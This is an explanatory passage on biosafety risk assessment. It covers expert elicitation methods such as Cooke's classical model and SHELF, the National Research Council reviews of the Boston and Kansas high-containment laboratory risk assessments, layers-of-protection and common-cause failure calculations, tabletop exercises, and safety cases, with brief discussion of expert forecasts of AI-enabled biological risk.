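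SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgments. A facilitator then helps the group agree on a single probability distribution, the one that a rational and impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion. The method works best when the evidence is indirect and needs interpretation, such as animal data that may not apply to people. It relies heavily on the facilitator, since a forceful expert can dominate the group.

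Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts on seed questions and weights their judgments by those scores. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. The bibliography *SEJ applications* (2022) lists 47 publications on ecosystems and public health, with subjects ranging from bacteria in chicken processing to COVID-19 in English primary schools. The model's great advantage is that it produces evidence of how well the experts perform. But good seed questions are hard to write, and Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. An analyst can also combine approaches, for instance by running an IDEA discussion and then applying Cooke's weights.

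### How Cooke's model scores an expert

Three values divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If an expert's ranges are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* seed questions, the analyst works out the share *s*ₖ of true answers that fell in each interval *k* and measures how far the shares are from the expected ones:

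*T* = 2*N* × Σₖ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

An interval with no answers in it contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ *T*)

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. The table applies the formula to six experts who each answered ten seed questions.

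| True answers in the four intervals | Inside the 90% range | *T* | Calibration score *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 8, 2 | 8 of 10 | 14.75 | 0.002 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 15.01 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The expert with counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 gets the highest score possible with ten questions. The expert with 4, 1, 1, 4 gave ranges that were far too narrow and scores about 160,000 times lower. The expert with 0, 0, 8, 2 gave ranges that contained eight of the ten answers, as many as the top scorer's, but gets a lower score because the estimates were too low every time. Ten questions are too few to identify poor calibration reliably, though. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four times in ten still scores 0.10, above the conventional cut-off of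 0.05.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest span that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢₖ is the fraction of that span taken up by the expert's interval *k* on question *i*, the information score is

*I* = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ᵢₖ)

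Suppose the extended span runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 10, 50 and 90 divides it into intervals of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 of its length, and scores 0.04. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score *C* times the information score *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives this combined distribution the best score on the seed questions, which they call optimising the weights. The weights depend mostly on calibration, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. If the 1, 4, 4, 1 expert always gave the wide range above and the 4, 1, 1, 4 expert always gave the narrow one, the first expert would still get about 5,000 times the weight of the second.

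### Does performance weighting beat a simple average?

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases in early comparisons, which picked the winner by the product of calibration and information, the same formula that sets the weights. The comparisons also used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them.

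Cross-validation is a fairer test of performance weights because the analyst sets them on some of the seed questions and judges the result on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied this test to 33 studies. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and in 26 when 80% of the questions were used to set them and the other 20% to test them. In cross-validation, performance-weighted judgments were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but only about three-quarters as statistically accurate.

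So performance weighting does better mainly by giving narrower ranges. This helps a committee using the break-even test, because a narrower range is more likely to fall entirely on one side of break-even, but it is also more likely to exclude the true value.

In the foodborne disease study, optimised performance weights matched or beat equal weights on the combined score in 69% of 505 panels, but equal weights were slightly more accurate on average. Equal weights were more accurate at every panel size from four to seven experts, while performance weights were more accurate at most sizes from eight upwards. These comparisons tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, so they probably make performance weighting look better than it is.

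*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) raises a different objection, that the formula for *C* treats every seed question as separate evidence. If eight of the questions are about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one unexpected worldwide surge makes a good expert wrong on all eight. In simulations with strongly related questions, the standard score failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates depend on the model of how the questions are related.

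Correcting the score makes it fairer to experts, but in Calleo's simulations it didn't improve the panel's answers to new questions. The choice of cut-off mattered more. Performance weights without an optimised cut-off reduced error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, but those with one reduced it little or not at all because they gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts.

Critics also object that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst picks, and that the calibration score doesn't always reward honesty. The table shows that an expert whose ranges caught all ten answers would have scored higher by deliberately making two of them miss. Other researchers doubt that calculating these weights is worth the effort. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well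 as the alternatives, or only slightly worse.

There is a stronger case for asking seed questions than for any particular weights. Colson and Cooke reported in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. In the foodborne disease study, only 11% of the experts' scores were above 0.05, and Nane and colleagues note that nobody can tell beforehand who will do well. A biosafety committee with five experts should probably use equal weights and publish the seed results beside them. Before relying on the panel's answer, the committee needs to know whether the whole panel failed the seed questions.

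### When the averaging rule decides the answer

Averaging is harder when experts disagree by orders of magnitude, as they did over transmissible flu. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of an accident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a billion. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers' product, is 1 in a million. If the restriction breaks even at 1 in 10,000, it is worthwhile under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean.

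The right average depends on why the experts disagree. If two experts each have an even chance of having the correct model of the accident, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. If both are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, the geometric mean makes more sense. For severe accidents, experts usually disagree about the model, for instance whether quarantine works when nobody notices the exposure, so the arithmetic mean is the safer default. Cooke's model also averages arithmetically. The analyst has to choose the rule before the experts answer, and the report should print each expert's estimate so that readers can see how much they differ.

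### Eight experts and thirteen pathogens in Boston

The best-documented failure of elicitation in biosafety concerns a laboratory in Boston. In 2003 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded Boston University Medical Center $128 million to build one of two national high-containment laboratories. The building is in the city's densely populated South End. Its biosafety level 4 area takes up 13% of the space but caused nearly all the local opposition. Residents sued in state and federal courts, arguing that the university and NIH had not properly assessed the risks.

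NIH wrote a new risk assessment, and the state of Massachusetts asked the National Research Council to review it. In 2007 the Council's review committee found that the draft was not sound and credible and had not developed worst-case scenarios properly. The following year the committee advised NIH to organise the work around the three questions that Kaplan and Garrick use to define risk. It also described four possible outcomes of a release, ranging from no onward infection to an epidemic that keeps growing. The committee thought that even a qualitative analysis could examine how each pathogen's characteristics affect the chance of each outcome.

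NIH's contractors chose 13 pathogens, including Ebola virus, the SARS virus and the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax. To work out whether an accident would infect anyone, they needed to know how many particles of each pathogen a person has to inhale. Many of the 13 had no human data because the experiment would be unethical. NIH therefore convened eight biodefence specialists and laboratory researchers for what it called a modified Delphi process. The experts voted on the doses that would infect 10%, 50% and 90% of the people exposed, and on how much more vulnerable certain groups would be, such as pregnant women and people with diabetes. They voted first by questionnaire. In May 2010 six of the eight met for a day to discuss the results and vote again. They still did not reach consensus, so a third round followed.

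The National Research Council committee heard the first results in September 2010. In its November report, *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010), it declined to endorse the analyses as scientifically and technically sound. It called the contractors' use of opinions as a substitute for data "a tactical error".

An attachment, the National Research Council's *Comments on the Report "Expert Consultation on Infectiousness of Organisms"*, lists problems with the elicitation. The main one was that the consultation report left out the experts' reasons. It recorded their votes but included no transcript or summary of the discussion, and it didn't explain how anyone had extrapolated from monkeys or rats to people. The committee couldn't tell whether a panel member who had studied an outbreak of Rift Valley fever had been given more weight on that disease than the others.

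The evidence file was also thin. For tularemia, a bacterial disease, it summarised four studies of infectious dose, two in people and two in other primates, but the committee knew of eight in people and 11 in animals. For anthrax, it cited three papers on the human infectious dose, although nobody knows what dose any infected person inhaled.

Some of the questions had no checkable answer. One asked how much more vulnerable "young" people would be to unspecified bacteria, without saying how young. The highest increase the experts gave for any group was 30%, but in one experiment on mice infected with *Salmonella*, susceptibility varied by a factor of 100,000. The questions about dose used the number of airborne particles, but a particle can hold one virus or a clump of them, and a study of norovirus found an average of nearly 400 viruses per particle.

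The contractors then mishandled the uncertainty by assuming that one of the eight experts must be right. They also modelled a drifting cloud of Rift Valley fever virus, although the virus spreads mostly through mosquitoes.

The committee repeated the advice it had given NIH in April 2010, which was to begin with a qualitative analysis of all 13 pathogens and add calculations where the data supported them. Where the literature had no data, the contractors should look for relevant cases and argue by analogy. For example, past laboratory infections suggested that infected workers are an important route by which pathogens leave the building, and the contractors' example of a leaking centrifuge didn't cover it.

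The committee's criticisms of how NIH ran the elicitation are hard to answer, but its objection to using expert opinion at all is weaker. Arguing by analogy from SARS to another virus also relies on expert judgment, though readers can see the reasoning. NIH could have addressed the committee's complaint that nobody had validated the numbers by drawing seed questions from the human tularemia studies missing from the evidence file. If the experts' ranges had included the measured doses for tularemia, there would have been some reason to trust their ranges for Lassa virus.

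By late 2011 NIH had a 1,700-page draft. In *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011), the National Research Council committee judged the draft a substantial improvement but asked NIH to separate conclusions based on expert opinion from those based on data. The committee also objected to false precision, such as a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷, and thought the draft underestimated human error and unreported needle injuries.

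The National Institutes of Health's 2,717-page *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012) analysed all 13 pathogens qualitatively but modelled onward spread for only four: plague, SARS, 1918 flu and Ebola. It kept the Delphi results as one of two sets of dose estimates. The other set came from the scientific literature, and NIH says it used the experts' figures only where the literature had no suitable estimate. NIH also reports that the two sets gave fairly similar results, given the overall uncertainty. That is mild reassurance at best, because the experts had apparently received summaries of the same literature before they voted. The final assessment still estimated that an undetected needle injury would infect a worker once every 100 to 10,000 years, a range the committee had asked NIH to justify.

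### What experts have forecast about AI and biology

Recent surveys on AI and biological risk have mostly covered misuse. The most detailed is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Its respondents were 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

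A human-caused epidemic could start with an attack or a laboratory accident, so the question covers both. The headline figure of 0.3% doesn't separate them, so a biosafety committee can't extract an accident rate from it. The safeguards also mainly target misuse. Screening DNA orders, for instance, does little to prevent accidents such as a technician pricking a finger.

OpenAI's o3 had reached the virologists' level by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Most of the specialists surveyed had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. So by their own reasoning, the relevant figure was already 1.5%.

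Nobody will be able to check that figure for a long time. Ten years without such an epidemic would be very weak evidence that the annual risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

The novice trial run by Hong and colleagues provides a second comparison, limited to misuse. Forecasters expected about five times as many AI users to complete the core tasks as actually did. Experts underestimated what a model could do on a written test and overestimated what beginners could do with a model in a laboratory, so it would be rash to correct future forecasts by simply moving them up or down.

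The survey of national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens cite was also about misuse. Its question, whether AI "meaningfully" raises the risk of a bioweapon, is too vague for later events to settle.

### Seed questions for AI-related accidents

A panel on accidents in AI-accelerated research would need seed questions close enough to the subject to test relevant knowledge, with answers that the experts can't look up. Laboratory logs could supply many of them. Some possible examples:

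- Of the next 1,000 runs on a particular liquid-handling robot, how many will stop because of a spill, a dropped plate or a blocked tip?
- Of 200 AI-written protocols that biosafety officers have already marked, how many specify too low a containment level?
- In how many of a facility's last 500 decontamination cycles did the test spores survive?
- In the six months after a laboratory installs a robot, by what percentage do its staff's hours of work with needles fall?
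- How many releases will US laboratories registered for select agents report next year?

Questions about the future are better than questions about the past because no expert can have seen the answer, but they only work if the result arrives before the committee has to decide. Nane and colleagues used 13 questions for each panel, all about the past. The median was ten questions in the 45 published studies that Calleo re-examined.

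Calleo's objection applies especially here. If all ten questions were about error rates of the same AI model, one unexpected update could make every expert wrong at once, and the ten answers would give little more information than one. The analyst should therefore mix questions about models, robots, people and buildings, and draw them from several laboratories.

Even a good set of seed questions tests experts on common events, while the committee mostly worries about rare ones. Somebody who can predict how often a robot drops a plate may have no idea how often a dropped plate infects anyone. Analysts can narrow this gap by splitting the accident into steps and asking about each one, since the early steps are usually common enough to check. Good results on the seed questions still can't prove that a panel is right about the rare steps, but poor results are more informative. If a panel's 90%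 ranges contain only half of the answers from ordinary laboratory logs, its assurance that the probability of a catastrophic accident is safely below break-even deserves very little weight.

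## Building and testing accident scenarios

Experts can estimate how often an accident, such as dropping a culture plate, infects someone only after somebody has thought of that accident. Scenario analysis helps identify the accidents to ask about. Safety staff use it to look for hazards nobody has noticed, engineers to test whether existing safeguards would stop a known accident, and officials to rehearse the decisions they would have to make during one. A scenario can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another. For example, a committee can learn from a vivid story who has the authority to shut a laboratory, but not how often a shutdown will be needed.

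### Finding the hazards

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is the slower of the two common methods. A team that includes the people who run and maintain the equipment divides the system into small parts, such as one air duct or one length of drain. For each part, the team writes down what is supposed to happen, then combines the relevant properties, such as flow, pressure and temperature, with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what already prevents it.

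*Applying the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) method* (Harsono, Waters and colleagues, 2025) describes how to analyse such accidents. The paper, from the Pirbright Institute, a British centre for research on animal viruses, lists four that deserve close study in a high-containment laboratory, and guide words would lead a team to all of them. "Reverse airflow" means that the air pressure no longer keeps air moving inwards, so virus can drift out to the clean side. "No treatment" at the effluent plant sends live virus into the public sewer. "Reverse flow" in a drain floods the laboratory with contaminated water. "Less heat" in the incinerator leaves infected waste half burnt, and the people who try to fix the problem may let the virus out.

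A structured what-if review (SWIFT) is quicker. The team takes a whole procedure and works through "what if" questions under headings such as human error, loss of power and maintenance. For example, they might ask what happens if the power fails while the safety cabinet is open, or if a shipment arrives when the trained person is on holiday. The method suits mostly manual work. It depends more on the team's imagination, because there is no grid of guide words to fill in.

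Neither method can prove that its list is complete. *Applying a semi-quantitative risk assessment on petroleum production unit* warns that a HAZOP may not find the most important scenarios, and that its formal layout can make a study look more thorough than it is. The danger grows as systems become more complicated.

### Testing the safeguards

An event tree starts from one initiating event, such as a spill, and follows it forwards. At each safeguard, the tree splits into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in a release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission teaches this approach as a way to estimate risk when there are few accidents to count. Even a sound air filter lets some particles through, so a careful analyst also records how much virus gets past each safeguard,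 both when it works and when it fails.

Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which the oil and gas industry uses widely, is a simpler calculation. Harsono and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Choose an accident and decide how often the organisation could accept it.
2. List everything that could start the accident, and estimate how many times a year each cause occurs.
3. For each cause, list the protection layers and estimate the chance that each one fails when needed. A layer counts only if it is designed for this accident, independent of the other layers, dependable, and open to regular testing.
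4. Add any further condition that has to hold before harm follows, such as an animal becoming infected.
5. Multiply the numbers for each cause, add up the causes and compare the total with the limit from the first step. The gap shows how reliable an extra safeguard would have to be.

The first step, deciding how often each kind of accident can be tolerated, is a value judgment. Such studies commonly accept one worker's death every 100,000 years and an accident with several deaths every million years. No comparable figure exists for outbreaks of animal disease, so each laboratory has to choose its own. In Pirbright's example grid, the escape of a virus in the most dangerous class has the same frequency limit as one worker's death, which looks lenient for an outbreak that could cost a country billions.

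Pirbright's worked example is a blocked drain that floods the building with contaminated water, some of which reaches a meadow where animals drink. The example has three protection layers. Switches in the drains warn of rising water, sensors alert the control room if a valve is in the wrong position, and staff clear away large debris before the daily washdown. Each layer fails 1 time in 10, and a flood has a 1 in 100 chance of infecting an animal. The third column of the table gives the published results, and the fourth gives the results if each layer counts only against causes it could plausibly affect.

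| Cause of the flood | Times a year | Yearly chance of infection, all three layers counted | Yearly chance, relevant layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris builds up in the main drain | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Operator closes a valve by mistake | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Control system fails | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Debris blocks one of the other drains | 0.2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
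| All causes | 1.4 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 7,100 |

The published calculation counts all three layers as protection against every cause. But a valve sensor doesn't protect against a clump of debris, nor does picking up debris protect against a wrongly closed valve. Under the method's rules, a layer that doesn't apply should count as certain to fail. Applying that rule removes one layer from each row and makes every result ten times worse. On the published figures, the laboratory in the example needs an extra safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 14 to meet its limit of 1 in a million. With the corrected figures, the safeguard can fail no more than 1 time in 140, which puts it in a stricter reliability class.

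Even the corrected total may be too low. If the warnings from the switches and sensors both go through the control system, both are lost when that system fails, and the total rises to about 1 in 900. It also may not be right to count the washdown routine as reducing blockages, if staff were already following it during the years used to calculate the blockage rate. Harsono and colleagues use these numbers only to demonstrate the arithmetic, so they are not estimates for Pirbright's real drains. A reviewer should still look for the same mistake in real studies, because it always makes a facility seem safer.

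### When safeguards fail together

Suppose an event that could lead to a release happens once a year, and three barriers stand in the way. Each barrier fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which gives an average of one release in a million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a power cut. This is a common-cause failure. If *q* is each barrier's chance of failing and *β* is the shared fraction of those failures, the chance that all three fail is

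*P* = *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]³

With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than one in a million. The laboratory should now expect about one release every thousand years, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Even if only one failure in a thousand is shared, the risk is 11 times what it would be if the barriers were independent.

Adding a fourth barrier on the same power supply would barely change the result. Putting one of the three existing barriers on its own supply would help far more, because the power cut would then disable only two of them. The expected interval between releases would rise to about 90,000 years.

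Few laboratories know *β* for their own barriers, but an analyst can try several values and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the next step is to look for shared causes, which need not be mechanical. One contractor may calibrate every alarm, or one tired technician may be responsible for two checks. A mistaken belief that a sample is dead, as in the CDC incidents, defeats every barrier at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) treats common-cause failure as a separate modelling topic. A Kansas laboratory shows what can happen when analysts leave common-cause failure out.

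### From 70% to 0.11% in Kansas

In the late 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, in the middle of cattle country, as the site of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility. The laboratory would replace an ageing one on Plum Island, off Long Island, and hold live cattle infected with foot-and-mouth virus. The disease spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and deer, and the United States has been free of it since 1929. Congress withheld construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed the department's risk assessment. The department had to revise the assessment, and the Council reviewed the new version in *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). Both assessments covered accidents and left out terrorism.

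In 2010 the department described the risk from the laboratory as extremely low compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere, but it had not estimated the risk from elsewhere. It also hadn't combined its own figures for the laboratory over the life of the building. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* from that year combined them and found a nearly 70% chance over 50 years that a release would infect animals outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. That probability is equivalent to about 2.4% a year.

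The reviewers thought the true risk could well be higher, partly because the analysts had missed the daily washing of large animal pens, which throws virus into the air and puts a heavy load on the air filters. The pens have no cabinet around them, so the room is the main containment. The analysts had also overlooked the veterinary clinics next door, where sick and susceptible animals come and go. The reviewers did agree with the department that human error was the most likely cause of an escape and that contaminated objects, such as clothing, were the most likely route out.

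The department's 2012 update used event trees covering 142 events and put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11% over 50 years, or about 1 in 46,000 a year. This yearly estimate was lower than the 2010 one by a factor of roughly 1,100. The fall is more surprising because the 2010 estimate was for an outbreak, which a laboratory cannot cause without a release.

The department credited design changes for the lower estimates, the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *Homeland Security* (2012). In the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012), a new committee accepted that a better design might explain part of the drop but concluded that questionable assumptions had also lowered the estimates. In the update, earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than everyday operations to cause a release. This implies that people working with infected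 cattle would release the virus about once in a million years. Foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from a British laboratory site as recently as 2007.

The committee found that the human error rates did not appear to come from published studies or experience. For at least one escape route, the analysts assumed that the laboratory's staff would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled workers elsewhere. The clearest example was the 2012 analysts' assumption that everyone handling infected animals would always wear a respirator, although other foot-and-mouth laboratories do not require this. In the 2010 assessment, about half of the 70% came from workers without respirators who breathed in the virus and carried it out. The 2012 analysts also assumed that respirators fail 2.5% of the time. The study they cited covered workers in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and found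 a failure rate of about 75%, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012).

Other inputs were skewed in the same direction. The analysts assumed that a millilitre of spilled fluid holds about 36,000 infectious units of virus, whereas routine cultures typically hold between 100,000 and 10 million. They described such values as conservative. Multiplying inputs compounds their biases, so three inputs that are each ten times too low make the result 1,000 times too low. That would be enough to explain almost all of the difference between the two assessments.

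The analysts also treated each safeguard as either fully working or fully failed, which left out partial failures such as an autoclave that runs slightly too cool. They treated all the events as independent, too. Greg Baecher, who chaired the committee, compared this problem to the Fukushima nuclear accident, where one tsunami disabled several backup systems. He said that ignoring such links could understate a risk "possibly by many factors of ten", according to KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment*.

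The 0.11% figure was also far too precise. The analysts had considered chance variation, but they had not comprehensively assessed epistemic uncertainty or properly tested how the answer would change with different inputs. A reader therefore could not tell whether it might as easily have been 1% or 10%.

The committee thought the estimates for natural disasters were too high. For earthquakes, the analysts had used a kind of slow ground shaking that mainly threatens tall buildings, which overstated the likelihood of the hazard for a low-rise laboratory by a factor of perhaps 20. They also underestimated the building's strength. For tornadoes, they assumed that winds of 260 to 280 miles per hour would release all the virus available, without an engineering analysis of what would break at what speed. Even if errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in the total, they change the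 ranking of the hazards. A manager who relied on this ranking would spend money on strengthening the building when it might do more good spent on training.

The committee judged the update "technically inadequate in critical respects" and offered no figure of its own. Although the scenarios failed to measure the laboratory's risk, they improved its design, which the committee viewed much more favorably. The 2010 reviewers had objected to a plan to leave out backup air filters to save money and effort. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* found that by 2012 the plans had addressed the design issues raised two years earlier. The designers had also added a reinforced zone to withstand winds of up to 228 miles per hour.

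The laboratory still has no operating record to compare with either estimate. Builders finished it in 2022, and the Department of Agriculture took it over in February 2024 without a complete commissioning report, the evidence that its systems work as designed. An outside review had already found 5 failed, 117 inconclusive and 57 missing items in the commissioning documents. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) reported in July that the level 3 and level 4 areas were still not operating. It put the cost to the department at $78.4 million. Chilson (2026) reported in *Manhattan's $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says* that the known faults include problems with air supply and with sealing rooms. The department expected to finish commissioning the level 3 area by the end of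 2026. An event tree that accurately describes a barrier's design can still be wrong if the barrier, once built, doesn't work as designed.

### Rehearsing decisions

In a tabletop exercise, participants hear about an emergency in stages and say what they would do. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, ran one on AI and biology at the Munich Security Conference. That exercise was about deliberate misuse, but a biosafety committee could use the same format for an accident.

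*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group in an invented country poses as a biotechnology start-up and uses AI design tools to alter a common respiratory virus so that it causes paralysis. The 14 participants, senior figures from government, industry and research, received the story in three stages. In the first, 13 countries have about 55,000 cases in total. In the second, a month later, investigators identify the group. The third is set a year after that, when there have been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, and the participants have to recommend ways to prevent a repeat.

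The participants found the scenario plausible and thought AI was making such attacks easier and potentially worse. They considered existing security arrangements inadequate but saw several points where governments or companies could intervene. They wanted developers of biological AI tools to take the lead on safeguards, an international forum to coordinate the work, and rules that preserve the scientific benefits. Of the specific measures they compared, managed access, which limits powerful tools to vetted users, ranked highest. Controls on training data ranked lowest, although the group hardly discussed data that is private or doesn't exist yet.

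None of this is evidence about how likely or how deadly such an attack would be. The figure of 60 million deaths came from a model whose key inputs the organisers had chosen. They assumed that 10% of infected people would develop respiratory failure (200 to 400 times the rate for polio), that all of those people would die without a ventilator, and that no vaccine would arrive for 400 days. The participants' view that the scenario was plausible is also weak evidence, because the organisers had chosen them and shown them a detailed story in which the attack had already succeeded. Detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though each added detail makes that exact story less likely. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues a few months later was a better test of whether AI makes such work easier.

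An exercise is much better at exposing confusion about who does what. If three people each assume that another will phone the health department, a one-hour tabletop exercise will probably reveal it. The National Research Council recommended such exercises for the Kansas laboratory because farmers, veterinarians, and local and federal officials would all have to act quickly in a foot-and-mouth outbreak.

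### Are scenarios just fiction?

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) calls "scenario" a euphemism for "speculative historical fiction about pathogens". In her experience, people usually turn to scenarios when they have no evidence for their claims. She then mocks the AI industry with a scenario of her own that recasts escaped AI models as viruses leaking from careless laboratories.

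Her complaint is fair when somebody invents the severity of an outbreak and then cites the death toll, or how frightened people were to hear about it, as a reason to act. It is much less fair to HAZOP scenarios. The blocked drain may never have happened either, but an engineer can raise the water level and see whether the alarm sounds. The engineer uses the scenario to decide what to test and gets the evidence from the test. Ignoring every accident that has no precedent would also be a mistake, as the release from the Lanzhou vaccine plant showed.

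Rasmussen's objection does suggest marking each step of a scenario as observed, inferred from similar cases, or assumed, so that readers can see how much of it rests on evidence. In the Munich scenario, the 10% rate of respiratory failure would be marked as assumed, and the length of the infectious period as inferred, because it came from outbreaks of the parent virus. A scenario with an assumed step in the middle may justify an experiment or a cheap precaution, but it can't support a claim about how likely the harm is.

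### Signs of a poor scenario set

A committee that receives a thick file of scenarios can check its quality without repeating the analysis. Some warning signs are:

- **Nobody can explain where the list came from.** In Kansas, the only explanation for the choice of 142 events was that the analysts had asked experts. The reviewers thought the list nearly complete, yet the event trees had no branch for power failures.
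- **Routine work is missing.** Ask cleaners, maintenance staff and animal handlers to describe an ordinary week, and look for tasks that appear in no scenario.
- **A written rule removes a large risk.** Recalculate the result using the rate at which staff at similar laboratories actually break that rule.
- **The final figure is far better than any comparable facility has achieved.** The Kansas reviewers distrusted the "vanishingly small" estimates because most modern, complex industrial systems don't perform that well.
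- **The list doesn't match the incident log.** Take the last 20 incidents at similar laboratories, leaving out any that the team used to write its scenarios, and count how many the set covers. If it misses five, perhaps a quarter of future incidents will also come as a surprise.

### From a scenario to a stop condition

A stop condition is an observation, fixed in advance, that halts work until somebody has reviewed it. A good scenario almost supplies one, because it lists the steps that would lead to the harm. The analyst works backwards from the release to find the earliest step that staff could notice while other safeguards are still in place. In the drain scenario, infected cattle in the meadow would be a much too late signal, and water on the laboratory floor would be rather late. An alarm from a drain switch would come earlier. The condition could read: "If any drain switch signals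 rising water, staff stop sending liquid to the drains until an engineer has found the cause and the biosafety officer agrees to restart."

Other stop conditions come from the assumptions behind the numbers. If a barrier fails 1 time in 100, the chance of two or more failures in 20 tests is only about 2%, so two failures would be a good reason to stop and check whether the barrier is worse than the analysis assumed. It also makes sense to stop if two barriers fail during the same event. With three independent barriers and one event a year, that should happen by chance about once in 3,400 years, so a shared cause is more likely.

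Each condition will sometimes stop work needlessly. A laboratory that applies the 20-test rule to a dozen sound barriers has nearly a one in five chance of at least one needless stop per round of tests. The committee should work out beforehand how often this will happen, since staff who face constant false alarms learn to ignore them. It should also decide who may stop the work and what evidence would allow a restart. The person who stops the work should not need permission from the scientist in charge of the experiment.

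## Writing and challenging a safety case

Once a committee knows how accidents could happen and which safeguards are meant to prevent them, the organisation that wants to do the work still has to show that those safeguards are enough. It does this in a safety case, a written argument that states a claim, breaks it into parts small enough to check, and gives evidence for each part. A good safety case also lists the reasons to doubt it.

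Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Railways, airlines, car makers and armed forces now write them too. In Britain, a nuclear operator must have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

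### From the top claim down to the evidence

Hawkins works through the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and nearly every word of it needs a definition. "Infusion pump" means the device described in the design document, as shipped. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These definitions set the scope, so the case does not cover a modified pump or an unusual treatment.

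The author then decides how to support the claim. Here the strategy is to address every hazard in the hazard log, which lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each hazard becomes a sub-claim, such as "Risk of infection is adequately addressed". The author keeps splitting the sub-claims until a test result or another document can support each one directly.

The most neglected part of a safety case is the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers often leave it out because it seems obvious to them. Suppose a laboratory claims that its steriliser makes waste harmless, and its evidence is that test spores died in the last ten cycles. That evidence supports the claim only if the test loads resembled the real waste. If the laboratory tested half-empty bags but normally sterilises tightly packed ones, the evidence is accurate but doesn't support the claim.

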